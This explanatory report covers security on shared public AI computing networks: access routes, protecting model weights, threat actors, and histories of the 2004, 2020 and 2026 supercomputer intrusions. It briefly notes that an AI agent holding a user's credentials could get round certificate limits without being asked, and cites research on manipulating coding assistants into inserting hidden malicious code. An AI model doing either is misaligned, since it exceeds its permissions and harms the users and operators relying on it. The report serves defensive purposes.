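# Monitoring misuse and protecting model weights on shared public computing networks

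## What is a federated public compute network, and what has to be guarded?

A federated public compute network gives researchers time on large computers owned by many different organizations. A public body pays for much of the computing, decides who may use it and sets common rules, while universities, government laboratories and cloud companies run the machines. The whole network is called a federation, and each member with its own machines and administrators is called a site. Physicists and climate scientists have shared supercomputers for decades. Since 2024 the United States, the European Union and Britain have built or enlarged such networks for artificial intelligence, because training a large model takes more processors than most universities can buy.

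A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. The training program adjusts these weights step by step until the model does its task well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The operators of a public network therefore have reason to find out who is training what, to notice dangerous or unauthorised work, and to prevent the theft of finished models. How far they can do so depends on how a job runs and who controls which part of the system.

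### From proposal to finished model

*NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress report from the National Science Foundation, describes a model that identifies crop pests. Researchers at the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture trained it on the American network, using more than 134 million images paired with text. Suppose a researcher at a British university wants to train a similar model on Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine, at the University of Bristol.

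The researcher first submits a proposal to the national programme. If the reviewers approve it, the named project receives an allocation, which is an amount of computing time for a fixed period. The British programme measures this time in GPU hours. A GPU is the type of processor used for most AI training. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets out three routes of different sizes, and a separate UK government open-access call covers larger projects. The last column below shows how many GPUs each grant would keep running day and night.

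| Route | GPU hours | Period | GPUs in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway (first-time users, tests) | up to 10,000 | 3 months | up to 5 |
| Rapid Access (small and medium-sized companies) | up to 20,000 | 3 months | up to 9 |
| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |
| Open-access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 |

The largest of these grants gives one team computing time equal to about eleven days' use of the entire Bristol machine.

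The user next needs an account. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI, and BriCS's *Setup* instructions require a new user to have either a place on an approved award, which the project lead grants, or an invitation to a project. The user then signs in to a web portal, for instance with a university login, in which case the home university vouches for the user.

Most users reach the supercomputer itself with an SSH key, a pair of files that lets someone log in to a remote machine without typing a password. One of the files, the private key, must stay secret. Isambard-AI also requires a signed certificate, which users fetch through the portal and which expires after 12 hours, according to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*. Cambridge, the other British site, requires a one-time code at login, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. This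 is multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password or key.

The user connects to the supercomputer through a login node, a shared machine for editing files and submitting work. Heavy computing there is against the rules because it would slow everyone else down. To run a heavy job, the user writes a short script that names the program and the processors it needs, and submits it to the scheduler. The scheduler queues jobs, assigns them to processors and records the resources each one uses. Isambard-AI, like many supercomputers, uses a scheduler called Slurm. The user can then log out, and the job starts when its turn comes and runs with nobody watching.

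A job runs on compute nodes, the individual computers in the machine. Each Isambard-AI node has four GPUs, and BriCS's *How Isambard works* describes the budget in node hours, so one GPU running for one hour uses a quarter of a node hour. When the job ends, Slurm frees the nodes for other users. People can also use the machine through notebooks in a web browser. The design paper *Isambard-AI* (2024) presents this as the machine's main departure from older supercomputers, intended for people who learned to work in commercial clouds.

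During training, the program regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The checkpoints go to storage that every compute node can reach. Each Isambard-AI user has 5 tebibytes of scratch space. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 140 gigabytes, so one user's scratch space could hold nearly forty copies of it. Projects also have a common area of up to 200 tebibytes, which includes a public folder that every user of every project can read. BriCS warns against keeping sensitive material in that folder. If someone copied a checkpoint there by mistake, every user could read the model's weights without breaking in.

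Finally, the researcher copies the weights off the machine. BriCS backs up nothing and makes users responsible for copying important data to their own storage before the project ends. A large outgoing transfer in a project's last week could therefore be either a legitimate user following this policy or someone stealing the weights.

### What is central and what each site keeps

DSIT, the British science department, divided responsibilities between centre and site unusually clearly when it sought a host for a new £750 million computer. Under its *Expression of Interest* (2026), the department keeps control of the access policy, and the programme's policy governs who gets computing time. The host runs the site, and its duties include "ensuring the security and resilience of the service".

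Most federations handle allocation and policy centrally. They split identity management among the home university, which confirms who a person is, a common login service, which passes the confirmation on, and the site, which decides which project accounts that person may open. Each site manages everything closer to the hardware. It employs its own administrators, whose accounts can typically read and change any file on the system. They install security fixes on their own timetable and keep their own logs of who connected, from where, and what ran. After a break-in, the first evidence usually comes from those logs and goes to an incident response team, which coordinates the investigation and containment.

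As a result, no single office sees both a project's proposal and its jobs. Reviewers at the centre have read the proposal but do not see the jobs. An administrator may see 300 GPUs busy for a week without having read the proposal. To learn whether the crop-pest project really trained a crop-pest model, someone has to compare the proposal with the jobs.

A central body can still set minimum standards for its sites. DSIT wants the new host to hold two security certificates, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus, or to have a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028. It will also consider whether the host can meet a version of the government's Cyber Assessment Framework adapted to supercomputers, with requirements on access control, monitoring, staff training and incident planning. The first phase of the machine should open in early 2028, so users could be using it for most of a year before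 the certificates are due.

### The main networks in late 2026

The American network is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot under the National Science Foundation (NSF) in January 2024. It distributes resources that other bodies own, including federal agencies, university centres and companies. According to NSF's list, Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure cloud credits during the pilot, and Nvidia pledged $24 million worth of computing on its own cloud. A NAIRR "site" can therefore be a commercial data centre with its own customers and security staff.

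In September 2026 the foundation moved NAIRR towards permanence with a $35 million, five-year award for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators; NSF counts more than 800 research projects. The new centre will coordinate the providers, run a single national portal, and train and support users. Bruch lists seven functions for the centre, and none is security monitoring or incident response. The list comes from a press release and may be incomplete, but it suggests that security was not a main emphasis.

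NAIRR's open track, NAIRR for Research, allocates computing to ordinary projects through the portal. Its secure track, NAIRR Secure, is under the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. It explores protected environments for research on controlled-access data, and its partners' contributions mostly involve health records. NAIRR Secure is meant to keep the data that go into a model confidential. Theft of the trained model is a different problem, although a model trained on patient records may well need both kinds of protection.

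Europe's network belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body through which the European Union and participating countries buy and share supercomputers. By July 2026 it had deployed 12 of them and was overseeing 19 "AI Factories" and 13 "Antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). A Factory is a national service centre that combines access to an AI-capable supercomputer with training and expert help. An Antenna gives a country's AI community secure remote access to such machines elsewhere (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). The Factories are in 16 member states, and EU Reporter puts the joint commitment for Factories and Antennas at more than €2.6 billion.

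EuroHPC seeks users from companies as well as academia. EuroHPC JU (2025) promises start-ups access to its machines "within just a few days" through its Playground and Fast Lane routes, which leaves reviewers little time to check who is applying. The network's parts do not yet form one system. In April 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas* (2026) invited proposals to make the Factories and Antennas work together "technically and procedurally". EuroHPC also plans to select up to seven larger, industry-led "AI Gigafactories" in early 2027 and buy computing time from them, so private operators will run a growing share of the computing that European researchers use.

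Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has far fewer sites but one very large machine. Isambard-AI contains 5,448 Nvidia chips and ranked 15th in the world in November 2026, according to Salmon (2026), *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, which draws on the first official evaluation and the latest rankings. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects on it and on Dawn, a machine of 1,024 Intel GPUs at Cambridge. Since August 2026 Cambridge has also offered early access to Zenith, which uses AMD processors, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Zenith instead of Dawn. The government wants twenty times the programme's 2025 capacity by 2030 and plans to add a cloud service. Each addition brings another set of administrators and, often, another type of hardware to monitor.

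Japan's High Performance Computing Infrastructure (HPCI) links the national flagship Fugaku with the supercomputers of major universities and research institutes. Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, according to RIST's *User Support for Full-System Execution on the Supercomputer Fugaku* (2026). The law requires Fugaku to be open, and RIKEN's *How to Use* describes it as a shared facility for researchers in Japan and overseas. RIKEN, a government-backed research institute, houses the machine, while a separate foundation, RIST, manages the review and approval of projects. Allocation is slow compared with Europe's fast routes. For projects starting in April 2027, submissions closed on 5 November 2026 and awards follow in mid-February, according to Osaka University's *Call for proposals for research projects using the HPCI System of FY2027* (2026).

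Compute grants on Fugaku can be large. A weather researcher's notice, *Second consecutive year of HPCI/Fugaku allocation (FY2026)*, records 4,325,000 node hours for a single project, enough to occupy nearly 500 nodes for a year but only about 0.3 per cent of the machine's annual capacity. Fugaku was out of service by 16 November 2026, when RIKEN announced an intrusion. RIKEN gave no date for a restart, according to Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026).

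### Three tasks

Knowing who trains what depends largely on keeping good records. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Schedulers normally record node hours instead, which give an upper limit on the operations but do not show whether the job trained a model, ran an existing one or simulated a storm. The records must also identify users reliably. Banks verify identities through know-your-customer checks. In computing, the term means that a provider verifies who a customer is and, in some proposals, what the computing is for. Public networks already do something similar when they review applications.

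Even perfect records would cover only part of a country's AI work. Salmon reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of Britain's demand for advanced computing. Local clusters and commercial clouds meet much of the rest.

Monitoring for misuse begins after approval. Misuse means using granted or stolen computing time for a harmful or unauthorised purpose, and its severity varies widely. Mining cryptocurrency on a university machine steals electricity and delays other users' jobs, while training a model to attack computer networks could do far more damage, perhaps without breaking any of the site's technical rules. Administrators who do not want to read users' files can use telemetry, which consists of measurements of a running machine, such as power draw or memory use, that do not include the user's data. From telemetry they can try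 to infer what kind of job is running, such as training, inference (running a finished model) or cryptocurrency mining. This is called workload classification.

A job's purpose is much harder to infer. In one of NAIRR's showcase projects, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether AI coding assistants could be manipulated into inserting hidden malicious code. The team wanted to expose a weakness, but an attacker preparing to exploit it might run very similar jobs, and power and memory readings would not distinguish the two. A reviewer would learn more from looking at the proposal and the people behind it.

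Protecting weights is a different problem, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Many academic models don't need this protection because their makers intend to publish them, but the same machines also serve users who need to keep their models private. Britain's Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, provides computing to the start-ups it invests in, so a young company's main asset may sit on the same storage system as a student's experiment. RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels for protecting weights, each based on the strength of attacker it should withstand. One available tool is confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to a remote party what software is running. It can hide a model even from a site's own staff, but it would also hide a dangerous job from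 them, so operators who want both secrecy and oversight have to decide which jobs to keep secret and which to monitor.

### Four kinds of actor

An outside intruder has no right to be on the system and must get in through a software flaw or a leaked secret, such as a password. Security fixes and strict login requirements are mainly meant to keep this kind of intruder out.

A thief who steals an account can use a real researcher's name, project and remaining compute hours. Careful review of the original proposal does not prevent this, because the researcher who passed it was honest. Bristol's 12-hour certificates limit how long a stolen certificate stays useful, though they help less if the thief controls the researcher's own computer. A change in habits, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a different type of job, might reveal the thief.

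An authorised user who breaks the rules is harder to spot, because their identity, login and project are all in order and only the work itself is wrong. A team might be granted computing time for medical imaging and use part of it on a commercial product, or on a model that no reviewer would have approved. Software agents complicate this category. BriCS already forbids attempts to get round its time-limited certificates, "including by AI agents", but an agent with a user's credentials could break that rule without the user asking it to.

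An insider with administrator rights can usually read other people's weights directly, because the file permissions that separate projects do not restrict administrators. The insider may also be able to alter the logs that would show this access. Each site in a federation hires its own administrators, so the number of such insiders grows with every site. An outside intruder who breaks in with one stolen account can gain the same powers by obtaining administrator rights.

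### Why open research machines differ from a company's cluster

A company that trains its own models employs nearly everyone who has access to its machines, so it can vet them, monitor their laptops and dismiss them. One security team can see the logins, jobs and storage together. A public network has none of this control over its users, who work for hundreds of institutions, keep their private keys on computers that the site does not manage, and often leave when a project of three or twelve months ends. Its operators also cannot exclude outsiders, because the network exists to serve them.

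The software is just as varied. A company can restrict its cluster to programs that its own engineers have reviewed, but a scientist who invents a new method has to run a program that nobody has seen before. Zenith has no central set of packages for Python, the language of most AI research, and the University of Cambridge tells users to install what they need themselves. BriCS recommends that users compile their code on its system, which turns their source text into a program the machine can run. An administrator therefore cannot treat an unknown program as a warning sign, because unknown programs are normal on a research machine. An unattended training run that fills many nodes for days is also routine here, though it would look odd on an office network.

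Company clusters are simpler to oversee, but that doesn't make them safe. Public supercomputers also have one advantage over rented cloud servers, which customers can start at will and keep for months. On Isambard-AI, jobs can reach a compute node only through the scheduler, every hour counts against a named project's budget, and no new job starts once that budget runs out. This leaves a record of how much computing each project used. The record is only as reliable as the login, because anyone who holds a researcher's key and certificate can run jobs in that researcher's name.

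## How did intruders spread between research sites in 2004 and 2020?

Active researchers often hold accounts at several supercomputing sites, and in two waves of attacks intruders used stolen logins to spread through these accounts across much of the academic world. The first wave became public in 2004 and reached more than a thousand sites. The second, in May 2020, forced at least a dozen organisations in Britain, Germany and Switzerland to disable their systems, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*.

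The intruders in 2004 used old methods, which Fisher (2004), in *Supercomputing Hacks Tread Familiar Path*, likened to those of a West German group that broke into Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and several universities and military facilities in 1986. But by 2004 American supercomputing centres had joined their machines into a grid with shared users. The 2004 attack was the first grid-related attack that the security staff of one large centre had seen, according to Barlow and Sharma (2007), in *Unique Challenges for Incident Response in a Grid Environment*.

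### San Diego and the TeraGrid

That grid was the TeraGrid, a network of 11 American supercomputing sites. On machines he had taken over, the intruder replaced SSH, a program for logging in to other computers, with a doctored copy that recorded users' passwords. When a researcher used one of these machines to log in to a second centre, the intruder got the password for that centre too. He then logged in there as the researcher and looked for a software flaw that would give him administrator rights. If he found one, he could start collecting passwords again.

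*Tempting Fate* is a candid account of the intrusion at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, a TeraGrid member, by Abe Singer, a security researcher there. In December 2003 he had published an article on how the centre kept intruders out without a firewall. In late March 2004 one of the centre's systems automatically alerted him that a colleague had tried and failed to use administrator powers. He phoned the colleague, who had made no such attempt. The logs showed a user logging in from a partner institution, then within a minute from a home internet connection in the Pacific Northwest, and then on every machine where that user had an account. Singer phoned the partner institution, whose staff confirmed a couple of hours later that they had an intruder too.

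The centre had already installed the security fix for the flaw he probably used, but nobody had restarted the machine, so the fix had not taken effect. The staff rebuilt that machine and a few days later found another with the same problem. They then restarted nearly everything, leaving a few specialised machines for their own administrators to restart. By morning the intruder had taken over one of those and used it to send insults to every local email address he could find.

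The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *SDSC Statement on Recent Widespread Cyber Attacks* (2004), dated 8 April, describes a milder incident than Singer does. It reports access to a number of systems over four days, quick detection and "no major interruptions in service". Singer's account continues for weeks after that. After a spokesman told the press that the intruder had reached only outlying systems, the intruder took over the login node of a supercomputer, quoted the newspaper story to everyone logged in, and shut the machine down. The centre then changed the passwords of several thousand users. Singer does not date the shutdown, but it probably came after the statement, in which case the statement was premature but not false.

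One episode closely resembles the theft of a model. Someone at another university told Singer that he had found what looked like a copy of Singer's email inbox. The latest messages dated from a couple of weeks after the clean-up, but San Diego's logs showed no suspicious login to Singer's account. Staff took a few more weeks to find the cause, a misconfigured file server that let ordinary users read and change other users' files. During the investigation, the intruder erased a couple of users' directories, and the centre disconnected itself from the internet until it had fixed the server. Model weights on that server would have been just as easy to copy, and their owner might never have been told.

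The intruder gained administrator rights on eight machines out of several hundred. Singer lists six mistakes, including the spokesman's remark. He also credits several precautions with limiting the damage, including separate credentials for administrators, central logs that the intruder could not alter from the machines he controlled, and a standard installation that let staff rebuild a machine in under two hours. He still thought a firewall would not have helped, because the intruder came in the same way as legitimate users and often from the same outside machines. The security specialist Marcus Ranum, who had teased him about the missing firewall, conceded the point: "transitive trust, gets 'em every time". Transitive trust means that a site that accepts another site's users also depends on the security of every machine those users log in from.

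### A thousand sites and a stolen product

In May 2004, security staff from the supercomputer laboratories were tracking the intruder electronically when they saw him capture passwords to computers at Cisco Systems, a large maker of the equipment that directs internet traffic. They warned Cisco, but he copied some of its source code almost at once, before the company could respond, and part of it soon appeared on a Russian website, according to Markoff and Bergman (2005), in *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators*. The warning did not prevent the theft even though the staff had watched him take the passwords, an advantage that few owners of model weights could count on. Cisco said that the publication did not increase the risk to its customers. One expert on the case speculated that the thief mainly wanted to impress people in online chat rooms.

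The same investigators put surveillance software on the University of Minnesota's network, which the intruder was using as a base. Over two days they saw him try to break into more than 100 locations and gain administrator rights at more than 50. They alerted victims where they could, but at times he took over new systems faster than anyone could secure the ones he already controlled.

He was also reading the defenders' email. Wren Montgomery, a graduate student at Berkeley whose computer he had broken into, called him a "quaint hacker" in a message to system administrators. She thought the remark may have provoked him to erase her files and a year and a half of her email. He signed his taunts "Stakkato" and boasted of stealing blueprints of a fighter aircraft, a claim that deserves some scepticism. A spokesman for the naval air station he named said any attempt there had been too minor to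 generate a report. The White Sands Missile Range confirmed a break-in but said the intruder had obtained only weather forecasts.

Resetting passwords did little to protect the National Supercomputer Centre at Linköping University in Sweden. If a researcher typed a new password on the same infected computer at another university where the old one had been stolen, the intruder would have it within the day. On 22 June 2004, the centre's staff detected an intruder who had apparently entered through an account "whose brand new password had been stolen, again" (Nixon, 2004, *Yet another intrusion*). The centre disconnected from all other networks while staff checked every machine, which left it unable to tell users what was happening. A week later, the main cluster was still down, and users of another machine were getting new passwords by paper mail for the second time (Nixon, 2004, *System status*).

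Estimates of the wave's size grew over time. In its newsletter, the National Supercomputer Centre in Linköping (2006) put it at hundreds of sites, including CERN, MIT, Stanford and most Swedish universities. Ricker, Barlow and Adams (2008), in *FBI Major Case 216*, give more than a thousand between August 2003 and March 2005. They used the investigation's records and had FBI sponsorship, so their figure probably deserves more weight. However, it includes companies, military bases and individuals' own computers, and only a minority can have been supercomputing centres. Investigators estimated the cost in millions of dollars, most of it staff time spent tracing the intruder, notifying users and rebuilding machines.

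### Tracing Stakkato

At first, the FBI and the Departments of Energy and Defense seriously considered that a foreign state might be behind the attacks. The investigation involved 50 federal agents at its peak. Staff at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, another TeraGrid site, did much of the tracing. They followed the chain of compromised machines by hand through several American sites, then through France and Croatia, to a 16-year-old in Uppsala, Sweden.

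They also had some luck. The suspect had posted pictures of his computer screen online because his girlfriend had designed the desktop patterns. Open windows in the pictures showed him using a computer he had no right to be on. According to McLaughlin, who reported on a talk by NCSA's head of incident response, that evidence led directly to the conviction.

In November 2007 the Svea Court of Appeal overturned an acquittal and convicted the young man, by then 19, of breaking into the universities of Linköping, Umeå and Uppsala, NZ Herald reported. The conviction covered only some of the 2004 intrusions. He received a suspended sentence. The Local's *FBI investigates Swedish hacker* (2007) puts the damages at 181,467 kronor, about $28,000, while Computerworld New Zealand reports more than 200,000 kronor and lists the Linköping supercomputer centre among the recipients. His lawyer insisted that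 no one had linked his client's computer to the attacked machines.

The young man denied breaking into Cisco. A US grand jury charged him in 2009 over intrusions at Cisco and NASA, including NASA's supercomputing division, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets*. Sweden agreed to take over the prosecution the next year, when the charges were still only allegations, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California's *Kingdom of Sweden Accepts Request for Transfer of Prosecution* (2010). It was therefore investigators, not a court, who concluded that one teenager was responsible for the break-ins at a thousand sites. In 2005 the FBI was still looking for accomplices in Britain and elsewhere.

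Accounts also differ on how much skill the attacks took. Experts told Markoff and Bergman that the intruder had been particularly clever in automating the theft of passwords. Barlow and Sharma, whose centre traced him, recalled that he used few automated tools and was very persistent.

Similar waves of break-ins followed. In 2011 an intruder planted password-stealing login software on Titan, a cluster at the University of Oslo. Leif Nixon, the Linköping expert who had written the 2004 notices, helped trace the break-in to the account of a user at a European astrophysics facility, and found three or four large astrophysics sites around the world with the same problem. A 16-year-old Dutch boy was behind another series, which began around the end of that year and hit sites in Poland, Norway, the Netherlands, Germany, Korea and Japan. Nixon (2013) concluded in *Our Current Threat Environment*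 that the community's main threat was "a sixteen-year-old kid using tactics from the previous decade".

### May 2020

On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh closed ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, to its users after someone attacked its login nodes. Queued jobs kept running, but nobody could log in or submit new ones, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. The same week five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg went out of service, including Hawk in Stuttgart, and the Jülich centre shut down three systems. The Leibniz centre near Munich, the Technical University of Dresden, a cluster in Freiburg and the Swiss national centre also reported incidents. A journalist at *Der Spiegel* counted at least nine attacked supercomputers in Germany.

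The incident response team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, published details of two incidents at academic data centres that "may or may not be correlated" (quoted in SecurityWeek). Infosecurity Magazine reported that the intruders logged in with stolen SSH credentials from networks they had already compromised in Kraków, Shanghai and elsewhere in China. They used the machines to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency, and to relay their own traffic. According to WeLiveSecurity (2020), the victims were in China, Europe and North America, and the team could not confirm how the credentials were stolen. EGI (2020) added on 20 May that it had no evidence of an intrusion at its federation's data centres.

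The Leibniz centre gave the clearest public explanation. According to the security company Duo, the centre found that two weaknesses had combined. Some users kept their private SSH keys on outside computers without a passphrase, the password that encrypts a key file, so anyone who broke into those computers could use the keys immediately. A software flaw then let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. The centre cancelled every user's password and key.

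*IT-Sicherheit in systemkritischen Einrichtungen* (Adjei, 2020) contains the Bavarian government's answer to a question from a member of the state parliament about the attack. The Leibniz centre's main machine returned to full service on 16 June and its Linux cluster on 1 July. The government reported no extra costs for the centre and said that nobody could quantify the loss to the scientists who had been unable to work. Since 2019 the centre had held an ISO 27001 certificate, which Britain also wants from the host of its new supercomputer. The certificate covers how a centre manages its own security, but the keys were on other people's computers, so the Leibniz case is a reason not to expect too much from certification.

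### Eleven days at Bath

James Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Bath, led the response at one of the smaller sites attacked. His log, presented in June 2026 in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), describes a federation-wide attack from the viewpoint of a single site. Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 400 users, half of them students, and the university had no incident plan for the cluster. Its manager was on paternity leave, IT staff were off campus because of the pandemic, and online exams for the whole university were due to start the following Monday.

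The first warning arrived at 11.23 pm on Monday 11 May, when the absent manager forwarded an email about "issues" with ARCHER. Its subject line was weak, and the team began work only after lunch on Tuesday. By then, supercomputing staff were sharing reports of a coordinated attack across the UK on their mailing list. That afternoon the team found that one account might have given the intruder a way into Balena. They blocked outgoing connections to stop him from using Bath to reach anyone else. They saw no sign at that stage that he had administrator rights.

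On Wednesday morning Davenport found that the university's mail system was marking the team's emails about the incident as spam. At 2.40 pm the system administrator concluded that someone had compromised Balena. The cluster was offline within an hour, forty hours after the first warning. Late that night another site passed on signs to look for, including a program probably meant to alter logs. Bath later dated the start of the attack to 3 May, so the intruder may have had access for eight days before anyone at Bath heard of him.

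People logged in to Balena with the same password they used for every other university service, so standard practice would have been to reset the passwords of all 25,000 users. Exams were days away, and Davenport chose to reset only the passwords of people who had used Balena during the attack. He admits that the team should have been clearer about who those people were. On 19 May he told a senior colleague there was evidence that the intruders had done preparatory work, but no evidence "either way" on whether they had taken anything.

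Balena went back into service on the afternoon of Friday 22 May, a day after ARCHER. The team still did not know how the intruder had obtained administrator rights. They had been trying to rebuild the cluster on a newer version of its operating system, but they could not tell whether that version was safer without knowing the flaw, so they restarted the old one with updates. Infosecurity Magazine had relayed a claim that the attackers used a publicly catalogued flaw. Davenport thinks it was more likely a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet. He says that six years later, people without access to classified information still do not know what it was.

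Bath was relatively well informed that week. Jülich had told the German branch of Cray, which had built ARCHER, about the danger. The German branch told Cray's British branch, which told ARCHER's operators. Britain's regional centres kept much of what they knew among themselves, and universities without a link to one of them fared worse than Bath. Federations have since reformed how they share such warnings.

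### Mining, or cover for something else?

The press described the May 2020 attacks as cryptocurrency mining almost from the start. The evidence for this is good in EGI's two incidents, because its team found the mining software, which in one case ran only at night, apparently to avoid notice. Data Center Dynamics reasoned that such intruders were more likely to be criminals after money than the state-backed spies the FBI was then warning research centres about. In another case, intruders mined for months at a site of the physics grid that serves CERN, according to CERN's *Computer Security*.

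Mining is a much less certain explanation for the intrusions at the other sites. Edinburgh called reports of mining on ARCHER "incorrect", and The Block amended its article, *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), accordingly. Duo found signs of mining at only some sites. The Leibniz centre found no evidence that anyone had read or altered users' data, and in August the Bavarian government still did not know who the culprits were or what their aim was. Davenport and others at Bath suspected that the mining "might well be camouflage".

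The cryptocurrency mining could have been camouflage, but nobody has published evidence of what it would have been hiding. No centre reported stolen research, though this is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because an intruder with administrator rights and a tool for altering logs could have removed the traces. The intruders may also have had more than one motive. EGI's team did not know whether its own two incidents were connected, and several groups could have been trading or reusing the same stolen keys. The best-supported reading is that some intruders mined cryptocurrency and that the purpose of the rest is unknown.

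The following year, the Slovak security company ESET discovered that at least one quieter group had been inside supercomputers at about the same time. The group's small but sophisticated malware, which ESET named Kobalos, had infected supercomputing clusters, a large Asian internet provider and a North American security vendor, among others. *Kobalos, a complex Linux malware targets high-performance computing clusters* (Paganini, 2021) dates the malware's first traces to late 2019. Kobalos let its operators read and write any file on a machine. They also used essentially the same method as Stakkato. On most infected systems, ESET explained, they had tampered with the SSH program so that it stole the credentials of anyone who logged in from there to another machine.

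Data Center Dynamics reported that Kobalos did no mining or other heavy computing, and that ESET could not determine what its operators wanted because it had never captured their network traffic. ESET described the May 2020 incidents as "perhaps unrelated", according to Help Net Security's *Linux malware backdoors supercomputers*. Kobalos therefore does not settle the argument about motive, but it shows that an intruder could hold full access to a research cluster without using noticeable computing power. Measuring power draw or processor load would be a poor way to find such an intruder.

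### Why stolen logins travelled so far

In 2013 Nixon attributed 90 per cent of incidents in the research computing community to stolen or weak SSH credentials. The accounts most useful to a thief belong to the most active scientists. Davenport explains that researchers in Britain start on a university cluster and work up to regional and national machines, and that heavy users and their research students collect accounts on as many as they can. The centre at Aachen found that it was unaffected in May 2020, but RWTH Aachen University's *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) still urged its users with accounts at the affected centres to change their passwords and, if necessary, their keys.

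An intruder can use a victim's SSH files to find where else the victim has accounts. SSH normally keeps a list of the machines a user has visited, and often a file of settings for reaching them. Davenport calls the pair "the answer to a villain's prayer". According to Barlow and Sharma, the Stakkato intruder always checked the list of visited machines.

The site under attack stores only the public half of a user's key, so it cannot tell whether the private half has a passphrase or which computers hold it. After May 2020 both Leibniz and ARCHER told users to protect their keys with passphrases, but neither could check that they had. A passphrase protects a key file copied from a disk, but it does little against the method used in 2004 and by Kobalos, in which the user types the secret on a computer that the intruder already controls. ESET recommended multi-factor authentication, which has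 since spread through the federations. San Diego had adopted it by early 2005, but only for administrators of its most critical machines, because Singer judged it too expensive for thousands of users.

Staff at different sites also trusted one another. In an undated case that Barlow and Sharma describe, an intruder took over a TeraGrid network administrator's desktop computer and used it to reach a machine that monitored network traffic, where he collected more passwords. He then posed as the administrator in a chat and asked a colleague for administrator access to a login node, claiming to have spotted an intruder there. The colleague offered to look himself but would not hand over the password. The colleague apparently learned that he had been chatting with an impostor only when the real administrator came back online.

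After getting in as ordinary users, intruders usually still needed administrator rights, and the sites had more control over this second step. According to Nixon, intruders almost always gained these rights by exploiting known flaws for which a fix was available or by using stolen administrator passwords. Supercomputer operators install fixes slowly because updates interrupt long jobs. Bath allowed jobs to run for up to a week, so emptying the cluster for an update could take a week or more, and staff updated it about once a year. San Diego had updated its machines about once a month, but after the attacks it shortened that cycle and prioritised restarts over keeping machines running. Administrators of machines running long AI training jobs are also tempted to delay updates, although regular checkpoints reduce the work lost in a restart.

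## What do the break-ins of 2026 add?

In November 2026 an intruder broke into Fugaku, Japan's national supercomputer, through a public web page and collected 430 credentials that users had stored there to reach other machines. The break-ins of 2004 and 2020 had spread from stolen logins, but the operator says the Fugaku intruder first exploited a weakness in the centre's own network and stole logins afterwards.

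### Through a status page

RIKEN, which houses Fugaku, has described the intrusion in public notices on 16 and 20 November and in a report to a science ministry committee on 3 December. The intruder was active from 10 to 13 November and began with a dashboard on the open internet that showed how the machine was running. From there the intruder reached the internal network that staff use to operate Fugaku, manipulated several servers and left unauthorised programs on some of them, according to 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of the first notice.

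RIKEN later changed its explanation of how this was possible. On 16 November it was still investigating the method, but its first listed remedy was to deal with the software flaw that the intruder had exploited. The December report ruled out a software flaw and attributed the break-in to a combination of separate settings, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026). Security updates alone would therefore not have kept the intruder out. Administrators can check their machines against published lists of known flaws, but no such list covers settings that are harmless separately and dangerous together, so someone has to examine how the servers connect to one another.

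The intruder had reached several servers, so Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, asked soon after the first notice whether RIKEN had properly separated its important internal systems from those open to the internet. His question appears in 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), which relays reporting by Nikkei Asia. RIKEN's plan to separate its public services from the management network suggests that it had not separated these systems properly.

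An outside company that maintains Fugaku's operating systems noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November, according to Jiji Press's *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (2026). That was two days after the intrusion began, which is quick compared with earlier cases. RIKEN confirmed the break-in the next afternoon. The table shows RIKEN's response from then on, in Japanese time.

| Time | Step | Hours since confirmation |
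|---|---|---|
| 13 November, 16:33 | RIKEN confirms the intrusion | 0 |
| 13 November, 20:59 | It informs the ministry | 4 |
| 13 November, 22:07 | It isolates the system used to break in | 6 |
| 14 November, 04:30 | It suspends Fugaku's service and blocks outside access | 12 |
| 14 November, 20:20 | It replaces the management keys | 28 |
| 15 November, 10:51 | It informs the other organisations in the national network | 42 |
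| 15 November, 16:18 | It emails users, stops all jobs and cancels every user's login key | 48 |
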